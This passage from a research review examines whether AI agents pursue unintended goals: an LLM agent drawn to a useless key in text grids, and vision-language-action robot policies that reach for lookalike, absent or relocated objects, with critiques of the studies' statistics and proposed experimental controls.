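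The researchers ran matched grids with the same walls and no key. They report the agent's success and accuracy there, but not how often it took the route where the key would have been. Success was 75.5% without the key and 71.4% with it, a difference well within sampling error. The squares visited in each pair of runs overlapped by 65.6% on average, which the researchers interpret as a substantial effect of the key. An agent that chose at random at every fork would produce a similar figure. For example, if each route has 12 squares and the two share only the start and the goal, two runs overlap completely when they take the same route and by 9% when they don't, for an average of about 55%.

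The appendix reports that reflecting, rotating or transposing ordinary grids made no significant difference to performance, but this does not rule out a directional habit, such as going up before going right. Both routes in the key test are optimal, so such a habit would not lower the agent's accuracy in any of these versions. It could still lead the agent to the key more often than not, unless the researchers put the key on each side equally often.

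### Training, prompt or insurance

The researchers conjecture that the task in the prompt conflicts with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. This is plausible, and if it is right, the key differs from those in the keys-and-chests game, where the agent had earned its reward by using keys.

A simpler possible explanation is the wording of the prompt. For these grids, it describes the key as something that can unlock doors, explains how to pick it up, and stresses that the agent must have it before opening a door. It also states at every step whether the agent is carrying the key. An agent with no prior interest in keys might take these details as a hint that the key matters. Where the two routes are equally short, taking the key isn't a mistake, since it doesn't lengthen the route and might be useful.

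Changing the prompt's wording would help separate these explanations. One version could leave out the rules about doors or state that the key has no use in this grid. Another could keep the rules but call the object that opens doors a "mat" instead of a key. If the agent goes for the mat as often as it went for the key, the role described in the prompt is enough to attract it. If it ignores the mat but goes for a key described as useless, the association with the word "key" is the better explanation.

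### What the probes of the agent's map add

The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A small two-layer network correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares. On grids where it reached 76%, a linear probe reached 39%. The reconstructed maps usually marked the goal's square as a goal, but they often marked its neighbours too, and they often missed walls. The square rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one.

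These maps could explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one, so the researchers attribute many failures to a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But some of this overlap could be chance, since a random move in an open room approaches a randomly placed goal about half the time. Moves that were wrong in the reconstructed grid were also usually right in the real one, which suggests that the model had better information than the probe could recover.

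These results don't show how the model represents the key. The researchers trained the probes on grids without keys, and the probes had categories only for the agent, the goal, walls, open squares and padding. The researchers could still run the goal probe on the grids with keys. If the key's square scored higher as a goal than a square with some other unfamiliar symbol, that would be the first internal evidence that the model treats the key as goal-like.

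Another probe was designed to predict the agent's next ten moves. Before the model wrote its reasoning, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing each move at random. This is some evidence of a plan, but random guessing is a weak baseline because paths tend to continue in the same direction. Single-layer swaps had no effect on this agent, so it is unclear whether the agent uses the information that the probes read.

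### Lookalikes on the table

Most recent robot policies of this kind are vision-language-action models. Developers build them by taking a network trained on pictures and text and training it further on recorded demonstrations, so that it turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The network learns by imitation instead of reward, but demonstrations can leave the goal as ambiguous as rewards can. If every demonstration has only one object on the table, "pick up the mustard" and "pick up whatever is there" call for the same movements.

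*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four policies, π0, its successor π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and Motus, on simulated tabletops where only the instruction singles out the right object. In one task, the named object stood among five objects of other categories. In another, it stood among two objects of its own category that differed in colour, size, shape or material. In a third, the instruction picked out one of two similar objects by its position, such as "left of the mug". The table shows how often the gripper came close to the right object in 100 trials. The guessing column assumes that the arm picks a candidate at random.

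| Instruction names | Guessing | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | Motus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A category, with six candidates | 17% | 34% | 82% | 76% | 41% |
| An attribute, with three candidates | 33% | 44% | 81% | 76% | 69% |
| A position, with two candidates | 50% | 36% | 46% | 50% | 51% |

All four policies used the named category to some extent, but none did better than guessing when the objects differed only in position. Zhao and colleagues counted lifting separately from reaching, so that a failed grasp was not mistaken for choosing the wrong object. GR00T N1.7 reached the object of the named category in 76 trials but lifted it in only 17.

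π0.5 failed to reach an object of the named category in 18 trials. In most of these, the arm lifted something else, and 15 of the wrong objects shared a salient cue with the named one, such as colour, shape or how one handles it. For example, when the instruction named a "yellow lemon", the arm went for a yellow lotion bottle, even though the lemon was also on the table.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the policy sometimes responds to one attribute without tying the whole description to one object. The lotion bottle fits this well, but the count of 15 is hard to judge without knowing how many of the other distractors also shared a cue. An arm that picked wrong objects at random would reach 15 or more about 3% of the time if 60% of them did, and half the time if 80% did. The higher figure is plausible because colour, shape and handling all count as cues. Someone could settle this by labelling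 all five distractors in each scene before finding out which one the arm took.

Ordinary clutter gives weaker evidence about attraction. Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025), in *Distracted Robot*, added between 1 and 12 household objects to simulated scenes, 6,000 in all. They chose the objects at random, leaving out any that would make the instruction ambiguous. Three of their five policies ran on all the tasks:

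| Policy | Success in the original scenes | Success with clutter | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 68.4% |
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 87.2% |

The other two, Octo and OpenVLA, ran on only some of the tasks, and their success rates also fell, from 17.3% to 11.7% and from 53.3% to 26.2%. Some of the failures look like responses to lures, as when an arm picked up a screwdriver instead of a spoon. But clutter can also hide the target or get in the arm's way, and the drop in success combines all of these effects. A lure test needs to compare how often the arm goes for a lookalike with how often it goes for an equally visible object that resembles nothing in the instruction.

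Rasouli and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0 on a real robot arm in 216 scenes, and it succeeded in 47% of them. After they added demonstrations that included distractors to the training set, success rose to 65%. This more than doubled the training set, so some of the gain may have come just from having more training data.

### Asking for something else

An experimenter can also ask a robot for an object that isn't there. Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, trained four policies on 2,000 real-arm demonstrations, each with a single grocery item on the table. They then put out one item and asked for another, so the right response was to leave the item alone. π0.5 did so in about 40% of trials, and π0, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5 did so in 10–15%.

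These errors are hard to explain as mistaken recognition. A policy that confuses ketchup with mustard should still tell a bottle from a bag of coffee, but the three π policies picked up the wrong item at high rates, often above 75%, for almost every pairing. Their training never included an object they should leave alone, so "grasp what is on the table" fitted every demonstration. Their success rate was at least 80% with one object on the table and fell below 10% as the researchers added up to seven distractors.

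The instruction can matter more when there are several objects on the table. Zhao and colleagues tested π0.5 on 100 fixed scenes, changing only the instruction. The arm reached the named object in 74 scenes, and when they named a different object in the same scenes, it reached that one in 72. But when they asked for "object", gave no instruction or named something absent, the arm still reached some object in 99 or 100 scenes and lifted one in about 65. The instruction could change which object the arm reached for, but it had little effect on whether the arm reached for one at all.

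In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result from the same kind of change. They asked for a different object that was visible and within reach, both in scenes from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, and in six real scenes. The table shows which object the arm approached or tried to handle.

| Setting and policy | Newly named object | Original object |
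|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

FastWAM and LingBot-VA belong to a different family of policies, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. Learning to predict this did not help them follow the new instruction.

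π0.5 therefore switched to the new object in 72% of trials in one study and 13% in the other. The likely reason is the training data. In the LIBERO tasks that Jiang and colleagues used, each scene goes with one target, so a policy can succeed in training by recognizing the scene. Zhao and colleagues varied the scenes and balanced the objects, so their policies had to use the name. A result of either kind describes a policy together with its last round of training, and an experimenter should report both.

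### Understanding, locating and acting

A robot that takes the wrong object may have failed to process the instruction, failed to find the named object in the picture, or succeeded at both but not used the result to control its arm. These failures can look the same to an observer.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the instruction had any effect by replacing its nouns with random ones, or the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, and scoring the policies on the original task. In scenes with one target each, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 96.6% with random nouns and to 64.9% with an unrelated sentence. On a set where one scene serves several tasks, it fell from 98.0% to 81.5% and 11.7%, respectively. The policy did use the instruction, and depended on it most when the scene alone did not identify the task.

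Simple probes could also read the newly named object from the activations almost perfectly, even though the arm went for the old one. But the probes used activations at the words of the instruction, where finding the word "milk" requires little more than that the network hasn't erased its input. Their success doesn't show that the network has connected the word to the carton on the table.

To test for that connection, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the positions of the named object and another object in five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six policies they tested closed it almost exclusively at the named object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

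Another test kept the scene the same but changed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the location required by the scene's original task, whatever the instruction. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly named object had been during training, even though it was now somewhere else. These last three policies seem to map an object's name to its location in training.

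This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 sticks to the original object. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues recorded which object the arm approached, while Zhang and colleagues recorded which place it approached. If the original object now stands in the new object's usual place, an arm drawn to that place will appear to prefer the original object. Testing this explanation requires scenes in which the original object stands somewhere else.

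Swapping objects also leaves something to grasp at the old place, so Zhang and colleagues ran a version with that place empty. π0.5 reached every target moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved 20–30 cm, and 24% of those moved farther. π0 reached 42.5% of the targets moved less than 20 cm and none of the others. This would fit an arm that heads for the old place and corrects its course when the object is close enough.

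To check whether π0.5 could locate the moved object, the researchers examined its attention, the weights that control how much each part of the network's input draws on the others. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the bottle's name to its new position rose from 0% to 30%. In π0 and π0-FAST, attention did not shift to the new position.

Zhang and colleagues then blocked parts of this attention. The instruction can influence the arm's movement directly, or it can do so through the image, if the parts of the network that process the image attend to the instruction and the parts that generate the movement then attend to the image. For this test, the researchers did not count a reach if the moved object stood in another task's usual place, which left 29 reaches in 200 runs without blocking. Reaches fell to 0 when they blocked the route through the image and rose to 64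 when they blocked the direct route.

The rise is the more convincing result, because general damage to a network can easily make it miss but would rarely make it better at reaching moved objects. It shows that π0.5 can find the object, but the direct influence of the words often sends the arm elsewhere. Neither change helped π0, which is consistent with π0 failing to locate the object at all. In the original scenes, π0.5 without the direct route still reached the target in 199 of 200 runs, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the conflict.

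The researchers used this to correct the policy without retraining it. While the network generated its movements, they strengthened the influence through the image and subtracted the direct influence. Over ten tasks, this raised the share of moved objects that π0.5 reached from 22.0% to 52.6%. It reached the milk carton in 46 of 50 attempts, up from none. The correction did not help with barbecue sauce, whose name drew little attention to the right bottle.

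Vo and colleagues changed the picture instead. Their system uses a separate vision-language model to find the objects that the instruction mentions, then blanks out the rest before the picture reaches the policy. In cluttered scenes with familiar objects, the simplest form of this method raised π0's success rate from 5% to 71%. The arm clearly had the skill to grasp the objects, but removing the clutter also makes the picture much more like the single-object scenes from training. The gain therefore doesn't show whether π0 had misread the instruction or just handled crowded pictures badly.

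### Little evidence about search

Nearly all of these results concern what the agent goes for. On an open table, as in an open room, an agent that follows features would move in much the same way as one that searches. The results with the lotion bottle, the wrong grocery item and the screwdriver are therefore evidence only about what the agent recognizes and targets.

The tests with moved objects bear slightly more directly on the question. A policy that returns to an empty place is not planning a route to the object, although it may still be planning one to the old place. The collisions are also suggestive, because the three main policies of Rasouli and colleagues seldom found a clear path. They succeeded in only 8–10% of scenes when runs that touched a distractor were not counted as successes. But a policy can imitate its demonstrations successfully without avoiding contact with objects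 that they never contained, so the collisions may reflect the goals the policies learned.

A better test for a robot arm would put the lure behind a low transparent barrier, so that the arm has to move away from the lure before reaching it. In the text grid, the experimenter could lengthen the detour to the useless key while keeping the straight-line distance to the key the same, as in the stepped layout.

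### Controls for goals given in words

Rewording the instruction shows which word attracts the agent. If the arm reaches for the lotion bottle when asked for a "yellow lemon" but not when asked for a "lemon", the word "yellow" drew it there. Zhao and colleagues generate many wordings for each task by combining sentence templates with different descriptions of each object. For a lure test, the experimenter should run the same scene with each wording, so that the layout cannot cause any difference in behavior. Some wordings should be absent from training, in case the policy has learned to associate a familiar phrase with a familiar movement.

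Requests for an absent object that the distractor doesn't resemble provide a baseline. Suppose a robot arm takes a yellow bottle in 30% of scenes when asked for an absent lemon. If it also takes the bottle in 28% of scenes when asked for an absent hammer, the bottle's resemblance to a lemon explains almost none of those choices. The bottle may just be close to the gripper or easy to hold. The test should also include scenes with a lemon, because the arm may behave differently when it has a correct option.

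Finally, appearance and meaning need to vary separately. For a request for a lemon, the lures could be:

| | Similar meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar appearance** | A yellow lime | A lemon-shaped yellow sponge |
| **Different appearance** | A green lime | A blue stapler |

The lemon, sponge, lime and stapler should be about equally visible and easy to grasp. A policy that responds to colour and shape will choose the sponge over the green lime, while one that has learned something about fruit will choose the lime. The experimenter uses the stapler to measure how often the arm takes an object that matches the lemon in neither way. To test role as well, the experimenter can give the lemon a purpose in the instruction, such as "get the lemon for the tea", and put a jar of honey on the table.
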